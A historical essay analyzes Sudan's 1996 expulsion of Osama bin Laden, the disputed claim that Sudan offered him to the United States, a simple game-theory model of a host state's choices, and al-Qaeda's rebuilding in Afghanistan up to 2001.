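The Saudis said they refused to take bin Laden because they had revoked his citizenship. That can't have been the whole explanation, because a state can admit and try a man who is not its citizen. President Clinton later gave a more convincing one, that they had thought him a "hot potato". Bin Laden came from one of the country's richest families and had raised men and money for a war the Saudi government had also backed. If he stayed abroad without a passport, the monarchy would not have to try him or face the embarrassment of pardoning him.

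American officials would have been happy for the Saudis to deal with bin Laden. Samuel Berger, then deputy national security adviser, told the *Post* that the first choice had been to send him somewhere with more "streamlined" justice. The administration spent ten weeks trying to persuade Riyadh to take him, according to *Clinton Passed on Killing bin Laden?* (Miller, 2008), an article for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project. One security official admitted to "a fantasy" that the Saudis would quietly execute him.

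The United States may not have pressed Saudi Arabia hard to take bin Laden. According to Gellman, he "simply didn't come up" when cabinet members or heads of government met the Saudis. The United States gave higher priority to stable oil prices, access to airbases, help in isolating Iraq and support for the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. Washington could still have asked Saudi Arabia to take him, but only through lower-level officials, whom the Saudis could refuse with little consequence.

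### No charge, and nobody to take him

The United States never asked Sudan to hand bin Laden over, though American custody was the obvious alternative to expulsion. The Counterterrorism and Security Group, an interagency committee under the White House official Richard Clarke, discussed the idea hypothetically. According to Berger, a Justice Department representative said bin Laden could not be held in the United States without an indictment, a formal charge by a grand jury. No grand jury indicted him until June 1998.

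A presidential directive of June 1995 had made returning terrorists from abroad "a matter of the highest priority", but only if they were wanted for breaking US law, and in the spring of 1996 bin Laden was not. Berger told the 9/11 Commission that the government did not yet know of any al-Qaeda attack on American citizens. Prosecutors would have had to build a case from bin Laden's payments to militants, and the defector who could explain what those payments were for had not yet come forward.

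Former officials disagree about how much the lack of an indictment mattered. In 2001, Berger said that the FBI had opposed bringing bin Laden to the United States because it lacked the evidence to indict him. CIA officers told the 9/11 Commission that when the agency received "very spotty" reports in early May 1996 that he might be leaving Sudan, they drew up no plan to seize him because he faced no charge. Yet Berger and Clarke both told the Commission's staff that the missing indictment had made no difference. They believed Sudan would never have handed him to a hostile country, so there was nothing to pursue. Clarke said that if the Sudanese had been serious, the United States would have worked something out.

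The two explanations are compatible. The missing charge ruled out jailing bin Laden in the United States but not abroad, and the Americans' main problem was that they had no government to receive him. A CIA cable of 8 May 1996 suggests that the agency might have tried to arrange his capture if another country had been willing to imprison him, which is presumably the sort of thing Clarke had in mind.

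US officials asked other countries that were hostile to both Sudan and bin Laden whether they would take him, and one was apparently interested. The 9/11 Commission's staff did not name it or explain why no handover followed. Egypt fits the description, but nothing confirms that it was the country. Khartoum was also least likely to hand him to a country hostile to Sudan, since a trial there could have exposed Sudan's dealings with al-Qaeda.

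### Did Sudan offer him to the United States?

Erwa says Sudan did offer to surrender bin Laden, and that he made the offer himself in his talks with the CIA. He is better placed to know than anyone else who has publicly supported the claim. But he represented a government that badly wanted to get off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and the story became very useful to that government after September 2001.

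Other versions of the offer are vaguer. Arab News' *When Turabi offered his services to US* reports that Erwa brought a plan to kidnap bin Laden and take him to "another" country, not necessarily the United States. Gellman understood Sudan to be saying that it might hand bin Laden over "if asked nicely enough". He thought it far from clear that Sudan would have followed through, but he faulted the Clinton administration for never fully testing the offer.

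In *The Looming Tower* (2006), a Pulitzer-winning history of al-Qaeda, Lawrence Wright states flatly that Sudan made the offer. According to Miller, Wright relied on an interview with Erwa and noted that the story's most prominent deniers were not at the meeting. Miller's article first answered "yes" based on Wright's book, but he replaced that answer after a reader pointed him to the Commission's findings.

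Wright's point is fair about Clinton, Berger and Clarke, but it isn't enough to dismiss the account of the CIA officer who held one-on-one talks with Erwa. He told the 9/11 Commission that Erwa never offered to expel bin Laden to the United States or to render him to any other country. This officer had a motive too, because few admissions could have embarrassed his agency more, and he had a low opinion of the Sudanese, whose supposed moderates he described as "flat-out lying". So Erwa and the officer, who should know best, contradict each other. Gellman reported that a second CIA officer was in the hotel, and that person's recollection might help settle the matter, but the Commission's note on the alleged offer cites only one of the officers.

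The story that Sudan offered bin Laden to the United States has lasted mainly because of Clinton's own words. In a speech on Long Island in February 2002, he said he had not brought bin Laden to America because "we had no basis on which to hold him". Many people took this as an admission that he had turned down an offer. In April 2004 he told the Commission that Sudan had never made one, and that he had "misspoken" while repeating press stories.

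The retraction was convenient, but the speech is weaker evidence of a Sudanese offer than it seems. In the passage Miller quotes, Clinton explains why the United States did not take bin Laden and mentions no offer. The discussion in Clarke's group could by itself explain the remark. Berger made the same point in a radio interview, insisting that officials had weighed the evidence against bin Laden without having a Sudanese proposal to consider.

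Berger and Clarke would probably have heard about a formal offer, so their denials are strong evidence against one. The denials are much weaker evidence against a vague offer, because the two men might not have heard about a hint that Erwa dropped in a hotel room and a skeptical CIA officer chose not to pass on.

Carney's account is more awkward for the administration because he was its own ambassador and became one of its sharpest critics. He told the Commission that the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, offered no "carrots" to Sudanese moderates. He also blamed it for keeping the embassy closed after officials reassessed the danger. In his ADST interview, he said that Clarke and Susan Rice, who then worked on Africa at the NSC, showed no willingness to find out whether the Sudanese were serious.

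VOA's *Sudan* (2002) went further and presented Carney as saying that Sudan had been ready to give bin Laden up. But the examples of cooperation in Carney's oral history are the expulsion itself, a visit to two military camps in June 1996, and letters Sudan sent in early 1997. These support his complaint that Washington ignored signs of change, though they are not evidence that Sudan offered bin Laden to the United States.

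Much of the public argument concerned issues other than the spring talks. Rose's article dealt mainly with Sudan's intelligence files on al-Qaeda, which he says Khartoum tried to share from the autumn of 1996, after bin Laden had left. Ijaz first traveled to Khartoum in July 1996, so he could have known about the spring talks only secondhand. Rice, who had helped run the policy she was defending, told CNN (2001) that Rose's allegations were "erroneous and irresponsible" and maintained that there had been no chance of capturing bin Laden in Sudan.

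VOA also quoted Ted Dagne, an Africa specialist at the Congressional Research Service, who said that Sudan could have made such an offer through its embassy in Washington. This isn't a strong objection, because a government that wanted to betray a well-armed guest had good reason to use a secret channel.

The 9/11 Commission, which interviewed many of the Americans involved and could read their cables, found "no credible evidence" that Sudan had offered to hand bin Laden to the United States. That is the best-informed judgment available, and Sudan very likely never made a firm offer. Miller suggests that both sides could be telling the truth, if Erwa made an offer that his government did not mean. Something like this seems plausible. Erwa may have hinted at a handover but left open where bin Laden would go and what Sudan would get in return.

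Gellman's criticism still stands. The administration assumed that Sudan would refuse and never asked. But it could not have asked seriously without somewhere to send bin Laden, and it had not found a place.

### Carlos, Yousef and Mohammed

In 1994, Sudan surrendered another guest by helping France capture Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, the Venezuelan known as Carlos the Jackal, who claims to have killed 83 people. France sentenced him to life in prison. Sudan's cooperation is the best evidence against Berger and Clarke's certainty that Khartoum would never hand over bin Laden.

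The two cases differ, though, in ways that support their view. France wanted Carlos and was ready to try him. He does not appear to have brought Sudan any roads, companies or fighters, or to have mattered to its Islamist allies. Bin Laden had come at the written invitation of the president, had armed followers in the country, and knew which Sudanese officials had helped to move his explosives. Washington also went on treating Sudan as a sponsor of terrorism after it surrendered Carlos, so Sudanese officials could reasonably have concluded that a second surrender might not gain them much either.

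The rendition of Ramzi Yousef from Pakistan in February 1995 went smoothly. US prosecutors wanted him for the World Trade Center bombing and for a plot to blow up a dozen American airliners. After the United States learned where he was, Pakistani officials helped catch him in Islamabad. He had fled to Pakistan, and nothing in the 9/11 Commission staff's account suggests that its government had knowingly sheltered him. Pakistan had relatively little to lose by handing him over, and he could be tried in an American court.

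Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, Yousef's uncle, was a suspect in the same airliner plot. In 1995 the United States learned that he was living in Doha, Qatar, reportedly as an employee of a government agency. The FBI and the CIA feared that somebody in the Qatari government would warn him, so they looked for a way to seize him without its help, but every option seemed unwieldy or too risky. Officials waited for a New York grand jury to indict him under seal, and in January 1996 they asked the emir for help.

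Qatar first replied that it had Mohammed under surveillance, then asked the Americans for a different plan that would hide its part in the arrest, and finally reported that he had disappeared. The Commission's staff could not establish whether anyone had tipped him off. According to unconfirmed information, he had been nervous for months because of a warning from Yousef, and left for good after another of the airliner plotters was captured in December 1995. He later became the principal planner of the September 11 attacks and remained free until 2003.

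This happened in the same winter as the talks with Sudan, and it suggests how a request for bin Laden might have ended. The Americans had charged Mohammed, had a court to try him in and were dealing with a friendly government, but they still lost him. An indictment would have removed one obstacle to taking custody of bin Laden, but Sudanese officials could have warned him just as easily. Qatar's wish to conceal its role also suggests that even a friendly host may worry about being seen to hand someone over. Sudan, with hundreds of militants on its territory, must have worried much more.

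### A simple model of the host's choice

A little algebra helps to show why a host might prefer expulsion. Suppose that a government is harboring someone, and that other states are putting pressure on it over that person. It can keep the actor, expel them, or surrender them. The model uses these quantities:

- P is the cost of the pressure to the host.
- B is the benefit that the host gets from harboring the actor.
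- a and b are the shares of the pressure that the pursuing states lift in return for expulsion and for surrender.
- c and d are the costs to the host of expelling and of surrendering the actor, such as anger among its allies, reprisals, or embarrassing testimony.

If the host keeps the actor, it gets the benefit and bears all the pressure. If it expels or surrenders the actor, it loses the benefit and bears any remaining pressure as well as the burden of acting. The table gives the payoffs for P = 10, B = 3, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 6. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Sudan.

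| Choice | Payoff to the host | If a = 0.6 | If a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | B − P | −7 | −7 |
| Expel | −(1 − a)P − c | −5 | −8 |
| Surrender | −(1 − b)P − d | −6 | −6 |

Expulsion is the host's best choice if the pursuing states lift 60 percent of the pressure in return, but the worst of the three if they lift only 30 percent, in which case surrender is best. The two columns differ only in how much pressure those states lift for expulsion; the host and the actor are the same in both.

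In general, the host prefers expulsion to surrender when the extra relief from surrender, (b − a)P, is smaller than the extra burden, d − c. With these numbers, the host switches from one to the other at a = 0.5.

Raising the pressure can also lead the host to surrender the actor. If P rises from 10 to 15 while a stays at 0.6, the host's payoff is −7 from expulsion and still −6 from surrender, so it chooses surrender. This works only if surrender brings more relief than expulsion does. If a and b are equal, the host will choose whichever of the two it would prefer without pressure, however hard the other states press.

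Sudan was probably close to that last situation. The United States had asked for expulsion, not surrender, so Khartoum had little reason to expect a larger reward for doing more. Expulsion was also much easier for the government because it avoided a betrayal and a trial, and bin Laden left with its cooperation. Sudan probably had less to gain from harboring him than before, because he had disappointed as an investor. Rose reports that the pragmatists in the regime, who wanted better relations with the West, were gaining ground on Turabi's radicals.

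The host also has to believe the promises. If Sudan had expected surrender to lift only 70 percent of the pressure, surrender would have been worth −9 in the example, worse than keeping him. Sudan had reason to doubt the promises. Carney came to believe that Rice and her colleagues expected rebels backed by Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda to bring down the regime. This was never stated policy, but if Washington hoped the regime would collapse, it was unlikely to reward Sudan generously.

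Even the reward for expulsion seems to have fallen short of what Sudan expected. The State Department's director for East African affairs until that spring, who took part in the process, recalled in the United States Institute of Peace's *Interview # 82* (2007) that the Sudanese were deeply disappointed by the American response and felt that Washington had raised its demands. In the example, a host that expels someone believing that a is 0.6, but then finds it is 0.3, ends up with −8, which is worse than if it had let the person stay.

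The model treats Sudan as a single decision-maker, although Bashir and Turabi were rivals. It doesn't include Sudan's proposal to keep bin Laden under watch, or the possibility of a disappearance like Mohammed's. It also assumes that surrender is always possible, but surrender requires a country willing to take custody, and Sudan had none. Without one, the host can only keep or expel the actor, and a low reward for expulsion can lead it to keep them. At a = 0.3, for example, keeping the actor is worth −7 to the host and expelling them is worth −8. Pursuing states that want to hold out for surrender therefore need to find a country that will take custody before they stop rewarding expulsion.

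## How al-Qaeda moved to Afghanistan and rebuilt

While American officials were still looking for a country that would hold bin Laden, friends in eastern Afghanistan were already willing to take him in. He flew there on 19 May 1996, short of money and losing followers. By February 1998 he had stronger protectors, more camps and a steady flow of donations, and that August al-Qaeda carried out the first major attack it planned and ran itself. The expulsion probably set al-Qaeda back by one to two years. But much of the damage to al-Qaeda came from the pressure on Sudan before he left, and Afghanistan soon suited him better than Sudan had.

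### The flight from Khartoum

Bashir and Ali Osman Taha reportedly went to bin Laden's house in Khartoum to tell him he had to leave, and promised to sell his property and protect his rights. As bin Laden flew out, they visited Turabi and told him that bin Laden had left of his own accord. This account comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden's Years in Sudan*, which relies on unnamed people close to the old regime. They spoke in 2020, after Bashir's fall, when it was convenient to blame him. Gutbi al-Mahdi, the former intelligence chief, told the same newspaper that Turabi had also agreed bin Laden should leave.

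Bin Laden worked with the Sudanese government to arrange safe passage to Afghanistan, and possibly money for the trip, according to the 9/11 Commission's staff. He and his associates leased a jet from Ariana, the Afghan state airline. It refueled in the United Arab Emirates and flew on to Jalalabad, in eastern Afghanistan. His family, his bodyguards and some of al-Qaeda's founding members traveled with him, and dozens more militants followed on later flights.

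Other accounts describe a different plane. Bin Laden's spokesman in London said he had left on "his own private jet" with several wives, his children and 20 fighters, Evans reported that June. Bin Laden had once owned a small jet, but it crashed at Khartoum in October 1994, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Rockwell Sabreliner 40 in Khartoum*. Asharq Al-Awsat's sources said he left on a military plane, while according to an EBSCO reference article he flew first to Kabul on a chartered one. The Commission staff's account of a leased Ariana jet is the most likely, because the staff could draw on government records and the interrogations of captured al-Qaeda members.

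The only source for the refueling stop in the Emirates is the interrogation of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who is not known to have been on board. The 9/11 Commission's endnotes also cite Afghanistan's foreign minister as saying that one of bin Laden's planes refueled in Islamabad. Both accounts could be true, since there were several flights. A stop in Islamabad would matter more than the type of aircraft, because it would suggest that someone in Pakistan's government knew who was passing through.

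About two days after bin Laden left, Sudan informed the United States of his departure in a fax to Ambassador Carney in Nairobi. In late June Sudanese officials were still refusing to say publicly where he had gone, and Arabic newspapers had reported sightings in London, Ethiopia, Somalia and Afghanistan.

### What bin Laden lost

Sudan canceled the registration of bin Laden's main companies and put some of them up for sale. An American cable reported the deregistration of one major asset in early August 1996, and a senior al-Qaeda detainee later said that the government had seized everything bin Laden owned there. EBSCO instead says that Sudan, fearing for its economy, let him move various assets to Pakistan and then Afghanistan over several weeks. He may well have gotten some cash or equipment out, but the cable and the detainee's statement suggest he lost heavily, and Asharq Al-Awsat's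 sources also say that Sudan broke its promise about his property.

Losing his businesses in Sudan hurt bin Laden more than it hurt al-Qaeda, because al-Qaeda relied mainly on donations from outside the country. American officials had wanted to cut him off from those businesses, but they were probably the part of his finances that al-Qaeda needed least.

Bin Laden had been in financial trouble for some time before he left Sudan. The country's currency had weakened, some of his companies had run short of funds, and the authorities had become less helpful. He cut spending and appointed a finance manager whom his followers thought miserly. When the wife of L'Houssaine Kherchtou, a Moroccan member of al-Qaeda, needed a caesarean, bin Laden said he had no money to give him, and Kherchtou broke with him.

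The Libyans also left before the expulsion. Sudan told bin Laden it would give in to Libya's demand to stop sheltering its enemies, so he had to tell his Libyan allies he could no longer protect them. Several Libyan members of al-Qaeda angrily renounced him, according to the 9/11 Commission. Relations had already soured. Bergen and Cruickshank report that bin Laden had asked the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group, which had about a hundred men in Sudan, to stop its operations in Libya because he saw Muammar Gaddafi as an ally against the United States. Asharq Al-Awsat's sources say that Sudan handed Libyans over to Gaddafi. If that is right, Sudan was willing to surrender some of the militants it sheltered, though not bin Laden, the best connected of them.

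Other followers used the move as a chance to leave. Some kept cooperating with al-Qaeda, but many cut all ties. A separate account in Asharq Al-Awsat puts bin Laden's following in the winter of 1996–97 at around 400 people, including women and children.

Al-Qaeda also lost its military chief, Abu Ubaidah al-Banshiri, who had stayed in Kenya to supervise the cell there. He drowned in a ferry accident on Lake Victoria a few days after bin Laden reached Jalalabad. Banshiri was one of al-Qaeda's most capable and popular leaders, and bin Laden had to replace him as head of its East African operations. His death made the summer of 1996 much harder for al-Qaeda, but it was unrelated to the expulsion.

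### Who let him in

Three commanders from Nangarhar, the province around Jalalabad, flew to Sudan in early 1996 and made the offer that eventually brought bin Laden back to Afghanistan. *Usama bin Ladin's "Father Sheikh"* (Bell 2013) uses Pashto and Persian sources to identify them as Engineer Mahmud, Haji Saz Nur and Fazl al-Haq Mujahid, each from a different party that had fought the Soviets. They may have gone as guests at a celebration of Sudan's independence, which falls on 1 January. If so, bin Laden probably had somewhere to go before February, when Sudanese officials began asking Washington how to ease the pressure on their country.

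It is unclear how far the three commanders acted for anyone else. The Eastern Shura, a council, governed the province. Din Muhammad, whose brother led one of its factions, wrote that the commanders had gone without its permission. Bell doubts this because the council controlled Jalalabad's airport and could easily have stopped a plane from taking off. Din Muhammad also told the journalist Roy Gutman that a rival faction had issued the invitation. That is easier to believe, though he had a motive to say it because it clears his brother.

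The government in Kabul may have known too. Wahid Muzhda, a former official in the Taliban's foreign ministry, says a representative of the Kabul government was at the airport to greet bin Laden, but admits he has no firsthand knowledge of what that government's leaders discussed.

Some accounts give the main role to Yunus Khalis, an aging party leader who put bin Laden up in Jalalabad. Bell finds that Khalis was little more than a friendly host. When bin Laden asked him to support a jihad against the American troops in Saudi Arabia, Khalis refused, because the lawful government there had accepted them as guests.

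Nangarhar was fairly orderly. The council had kept the province out of the worst of the civil war and cared more about security and trade than about foreign militants' plans. Bell concludes that al-Qaeda needed only a few loyal friends and a local authority that left it alone. The 9/11 Commission's staff instead stressed Afghanistan's lack of a central government, which gave bin Laden more latitude than he had in Sudan. The two explanations are compatible, since the council kept Nangarhar calm and no national government had enough control of Afghanistan for the states pursuing bin Laden to pressure it as they had pressured Sudan's.

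Pakistan was the most important outside power. The 9/11 Commission thought it unlikely that bin Laden could have returned to Afghanistan if Pakistan had disapproved. Pakistan's military intelligence service probably knew he was coming and may have helped him travel. Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Afghanistan because of its rivalry with India, and it was backing the Taliban to get one. Its intelligence officers reportedly introduced bin Laden to Taliban leaders, hoping he would expand the camps near Khost and open them to militants bound for Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim.

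The evidence for this is weaker than the Commission's confident tone suggests. Its notes cite the journalist Ahmed Rashid, an intelligence report and an FBI interview with a former al-Qaeda associate, but no Pakistani official who admitted it. Still, Pakistan had a strong motive, and the reported stop in Islamabad is further evidence that it probably consented, at least by doing nothing.

### Under the Taliban's protection

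Bin Laden had avoided the Taliban at first. His closest Afghan ally, Jalaluddin Haqqani, came from an area the Taliban already controlled, and Bell thinks bin Laden chose Jalalabad partly because he did not yet trust them. In September 1996 the Taliban captured Jalalabad and then Kabul. That fall gunmen killed Mahmud and Saz Nur, two of the three commanders who had brought bin Laden to Afghanistan, leaving him with few protectors.

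The Taliban took over that role. Their envoys met bin Laden at Tora Bora, a mountain base south of Jalalabad, and assured him that he was safe. In December 1997 a Taliban representative played down this choice, telling American officials that the Taliban had not invited bin Laden, who was already there "as a guest of the previous regime", according to a cable described by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. They had not brought him to Afghanistan, but by then they had been protecting him for more than a year. Another representative warned that bin Laden would make more trouble from Iran if the Taliban threw him out. The Taliban had an obvious interest in saying this, but it was not an absurd argument after his move from Sudan.

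Bin Laden's relations with the Taliban were tense at times. He promised to be discreet, but in March 1997 he gave CNN an inflammatory interview. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, then "invited" him to move to Kandahar, the movement's main base, supposedly for his own safety. The 9/11 Commission suspected that Omar's real aim was to keep him under control. But the account in Asharq Al-Awsat describes a serious threat to the Arabs in Jalalabad between December 1996 and April 1997, which ended with a convoy of men and their families narrowly escaping. Omar may well have wanted both to protect bin Laden and to control him.

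The arrangement resembled bin Laden's bargain with Turabi. Bin Laden gave the Taliban money and supplied hundreds, perhaps thousands, of fighters for their war in northern Afghanistan. In return, al-Qaeda could train recruits, import weapons and plan attacks. Stenersen argues in *Return of the Sheikh* (2017) that bin Laden had come looking only for a refuge from which to campaign against the Saudi monarchy. The Taliban's invitation to stay gave him a chance to resume the state-building project he had left unfinished in Sudan. An internal al-Qaeda document from 1997 described Afghanistan as a future model Islamic state and a base for spreading revolution.

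### What al-Qaeda kept

Al-Qaeda had never completely left the region. During the Sudan years it kept a guesthouse in a suburb of Peshawar, Pakistan, and some of its people worked in Afghan training camps. But this presence was weak by the mid-1990s. In May 1994 its senior man there, the Egyptian Abu Walid al-Masri, complained in a letter to the leadership that his operation was "not much beyond the zero point". He had five full-time staff and five people helping from abroad. Bergen and Cruickshank, who quote the letter, add that bin Laden moved many of the trainers to Sudan later that year. By 1996 the old contacts were probably more useful to bin Laden than the remaining camps.

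The cell in Nairobi was a greater asset, and the expulsion left it intact because its members did not depend on Sudan for a place to live. It had supported al-Qaeda's operations in Somalia and housed the team that photographed the American embassy. Al-Qaeda also had people in London and shared an office in Baku, Azerbaijan, with Egyptian Islamic Jihad. In August 1998 its claims of responsibility for the embassy bombings went by fax from Baku to London.

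By 1996 al-Qaeda had working relationships with at least 20 militant groups in the Middle East, Asia and Africa, according to the 9/11 Commission's notes. Sudan could seize a warehouse or a farm, but had much less power over these relationships or over donors in the Gulf.

### The recovery, 1996 to 2001

Bin Laden's first public step was a declaration of war on the American troops in Saudi Arabia, dated 23 August 1996. His former bodyguard, Abu Jandal, said that the Sudanese government had prevented bin Laden from announcing it in Sudan. In the declaration, bin Laden expressed relief that he now had "a safe base" in the Hindu Kush mountains.

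Donations recovered as well. Fundraisers collected money in the Gulf, especially in Saudi Arabia, and sympathetic preachers and charity workers diverted religious donations. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, the CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent $30 million a year before September 2001. Between $10 million and $20 million of that went to the Taliban, so al-Qaeda spent between a third and two-thirds of its budget on its haven. When bin Laden first arrived, it was the Taliban who gave him a little support.

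American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 men trained in bin Laden-supported camps between 1996 and September 2001. Al-Qaeda itself was far smaller. Most trainees learned conventional warfare, which they could use for the Taliban or in Kashmir and Chechnya. The 9/11 Commission thought that no more than a few hundred joined al-Qaeda. Captured members' estimates of its total size ranged from the low hundreds to 5,000. One pointed out that any figure was speculative because members swore their oath in secret.

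On 23 February 1998 bin Laden and Ayman al-Zawahiri, whose organizations were merging, published what they called a fatwa, or religious ruling, calling on Muslims to kill Americans anywhere, including civilians. The Commission described it as the public launch of a stronger al-Qaeda after "a year and a half of work". Within a month organizers were assembling the teams for the embassy bombings. That spring the Saudi authorities arrested scores of people and broke up a separate bin Laden plot to attack American forces in the kingdom with portable missiles.

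On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda detonated truck bombs outside the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, about five minutes apart. The Nairobi bomb killed 213 people, including 12 Americans, and injured about 5,000. The Dar es Salaam bomb killed 11 and injured 85. Al-Qaeda next tried to sink an American warship in Yemen in January 2000, but its overloaded boat sank. The attackers salvaged the boat and tried again that October against the USS *Cole*, killing 17 sailors.

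The September 11 plot also dates back to 1996. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed disappeared from Qatar early that year and went to Pakistan, according to the 9/11 Commission. Bergen and Cruickshank write that he first suggested the idea to bin Laden later in 1996. American pressure had helped push both men out of their havens within a few months of each other, and they ended up in neighboring countries. They might have met anyway, since Mohammed traveled widely, but the moves made it easier. All 19 hijackers later attended training camps in Afghanistan.

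| Event | Date | Approximate time since bin Laden left Sudan |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war on US troops in Saudi Arabia | 23 August 1996 | 3 months |
| Taliban capture Jalalabad and Kabul | September 1996 | 4 months |
| Bin Laden's followers escape from Jalalabad and move to Kandahar | By April 1997 | 11 months |
| Fatwa calling for the killing of Americans anywhere | 23 February 1998 | 21 months |
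| Embassy bombings | 7 August 1998 | 27 months |
| Attack on the USS *Cole* | 12 October 2000 | 53 months |
| Attacks on the United States | 11 September 2001 | 64 months |

### How long the disruption lasted

The 9/11 Commission wrote that al-Qaeda mounted no major operation of its own until 1998 "in large part because Bin Ladin lost his base in Sudan". He spent much of his first year in Afghanistan finding protectors and moving house, and he also had to rebuild his finances and replace the people who had left. But in its account of the embassy plot in the same chapter, the Commission wrote only that the move "may" have contributed to the delay. It also listed bin Laden's earlier troubles in Sudan, Banshiri's death and problems within the Kenya cell.

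The more cautious version fits the dates better. Al-Qaeda's leaders reviewed the surveillance of the Nairobi embassy in January 1994 and agreed that it was an easy target. They then spent about 28 months in Sudan without attacking it, slightly longer than the time between the expulsion and the bombing. Abu Jandal said that some members objected because they needed Kenya as a route into Somalia, and that they gave way only after leaving Somalia and facing tighter restrictions. If he was right, the attack would have been delayed even if bin Laden had stayed in Khartoum.

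The Kenya cell had its own crisis in August 1997, which could have happened even if bin Laden had stayed in Sudan. A London newspaper reported that al-Qaeda's former finance chief had turned himself in to the Saudis. At almost the same time, American and Kenyan agents searched the home of the cell's manager, Wadi al-Hage, and members learned that his telephone was tapped. His successor faxed colleagues a warning that the group in East Africa was in grave danger.

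The final preparations took less than six months. Al-Qaeda had apparently decided on the attack by the time of the February fatwa, so it had recovered enough by then. That makes 21 months a reasonable upper limit for the disruption. The lower limit might be about 11 months, by which time bin Laden had settled in Kandahar under the Taliban's protection. The 9/11 Commission's staff statement on diplomacy described the period as "some disruption", after which he and his colleagues rebuilt.

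That estimate could be too long if al-Qaeda helped with the June 1996 truck bombing that killed 19 Americans at the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Hezbollah, a group with Iranian support, was mainly responsible, but the Commission's staff saw "strong but indirect evidence" that al-Qaeda had played some part. If it did, it was still able to help its allies a month after leaving Sudan. This would not contradict the Commission's statement, which concerned al-Qaeda's own operations.

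Al-Qaeda's weakness in 1996 came only partly from the expulsion. While bin Laden was still living in Khartoum, Sudan had already forbidden him from denouncing his enemies in public, withdrawn protection from his Libyan allies and made business harder for him. This suggests that pressure on a host government can restrict the person it harbors without making him leave. The expulsion lifted one of these restrictions, and three months later he published the declaration that Sudan had blocked.

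### A freer base

In a top-secret assessment in the summer of 1996, the State Department's intelligence staff warned that a long stay by bin Laden in Afghanistan "could prove more dangerous to US interests in the long run" than his time in Sudan. *Dawn*, which reported the warning from documents obtained by *The New York Times*, said the Clinton administration chose not to deter the move. The analysts wrote the assessment after bin Laden had left Sudan, so it could not have influenced the decision to press for his expulsion.

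Under the Taliban, al-Qaeda's members could enter and leave Afghanistan without visas, buy weapons and vehicles, and drive with defense ministry license plates. They also used the state airline to carry cash. Sudan had provided comparable favors, including passports and customs exemptions, but it seems to have opposed large training camps. The Taliban let almost anyone come to Afghanistan to train, so al-Qaeda could choose its recruits from thousands of men.

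Bin Laden still depended heavily on Omar, who protected him when other Taliban leaders objected. But bin Laden apparently preferred staying in Afghanistan to the alternatives. Iraq reportedly offered him a haven in 1999, when his relations with the Taliban were strained, and he declined. The 9/11 Commission described the intelligence on those contacts as being of uncertain reliability in its notes, so the refusal is only modest evidence of his preference.

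Al-Qaeda could probably have bombed the embassies from Sudan, since it had chosen the Nairobi target while based there and its cell was already in place. September 11 is harder to imagine without the Afghan camps. Sudan had welcomed bin Laden in 1991, but if he had stayed after 1996, he would have faced a government that was restricting him more each year and had begun to see him as a liability.

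## What the United States could see and do in each country

Afghanistan gave bin Laden more freedom than Sudan had, but the CIA officer in charge of tracking him was glad to see him go there. The agency knew the country from the war against the Soviets, and by 1998 its Afghan agents could often report roughly where he was. But the agency never seized him, and the Taliban were much harder to pressure than the government in Khartoum.

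### Watching him in Sudan

Cofer Black served in Khartoum for the CIA from 1993 to 1995 and later ran its Counterterrorist Center. He told Congress in *Testimony of Cofer Black* that the agency had closely watched bin Laden in Khartoum, along with "his people and his facilities". In 1995 bin Laden's men were preparing to kill Black, but his colleagues foiled them.

The CIA found out about three training camps he was funding in northern Sudan, but it still thought of him mainly as a financier.

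The United States then gave up much of its access in Sudan by withdrawing its diplomats from Khartoum in February 1996. Any CIA officers who worked from the embassy presumably left too. By the time bin Laden flew out in May, he was already harder to watch in Sudan than he had been when Black was there. Part of Afghanistan's apparent advantage as a place to watch him therefore came from the American decision to withdraw from Khartoum.

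### A new CIA unit and a defector

The CIA set up its bin Laden unit in 1996, while he was still in Sudan. David Cohen, the head of the agency's operations directorate, wanted to try a "virtual station", which would work from headquarters but pursue one subject the way an overseas station covers one country. The national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was interested in terrorist finance, so Cohen chose that as the subject and staffed the unit with about a dozen officers. He had trouble finding anyone to run it, but a former analyst, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Mike", took the job. Mike had noticed a stream of reports about bin Laden and something called al-Qaeda, and he suggested that the unit concentrate on bin Laden.

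The unit's breakthrough came from Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who approached an American embassy a few months after bin Laden's move. He explained what al-Qaeda was and whom it meant to attack, and described an attempt to buy uranium in Khartoum in late 1993 or early 1994 for $1.5 million plus commissions. According to McCloud and Osborne (2008), in *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden*, al-Fadl handled the first contacts, saw a cylinder two or three feet tall, and received $10,000 for his part. He never learned whether the deal went through.

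Al-Fadl had reason to please the Americans, who limited his prison sentence, gave him a home in the United States and protected his family in return for his help. But a second informant at another embassy supported his account, and so did material that FBI agents and Kenyan police collected from the cell in Nairobi.

Al-Fadl's defection was the biggest intelligence gain of 1996, and the expulsion probably had nothing to do with it. He ran because he had repaid only $30,000 of the money he had stolen from bin Laden and feared what would happen to him. He would very likely have come forward even if bin Laden had stayed in Khartoum. American officials would then have been negotiating with Sudan about the leader of an organization that meant to attack the United States.

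The CIA took time to make sense of its information. CIA's *Terrorism* (1996), an information report dated 26 November, described al-Qaeda's bargain with Sudan's rulers but dated the move to Sudan to 1989, about two years too early. CIA's *Terrorism* (1997), dated 8 January, covered a 1992 religious ruling that called for attacks on American targets. By January 1997, bin Laden had been in Afghanistan for more than seven months.

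Few people outside the unit took much notice. In 1997 a formal estimate by the intelligence agencies mentioned bin Laden only briefly, and members of the unit felt colleagues saw them as alarmists. The State Department did not designate al-Qaeda a foreign terrorist organization until the fall of 1999, more than a year after the embassy bombings.

### The "stroke of luck"

"Mike" thought the move to Afghanistan was lucky because the CIA had recently renewed its old contacts there. The agency had almost abandoned the country after the Soviet withdrawal, but when a Pakistani gunman, Mir Amal Kansi, murdered two CIA employees in January 1993, case officers went back to their former Afghan allies for help in finding him. They could now ask the same people about bin Laden.

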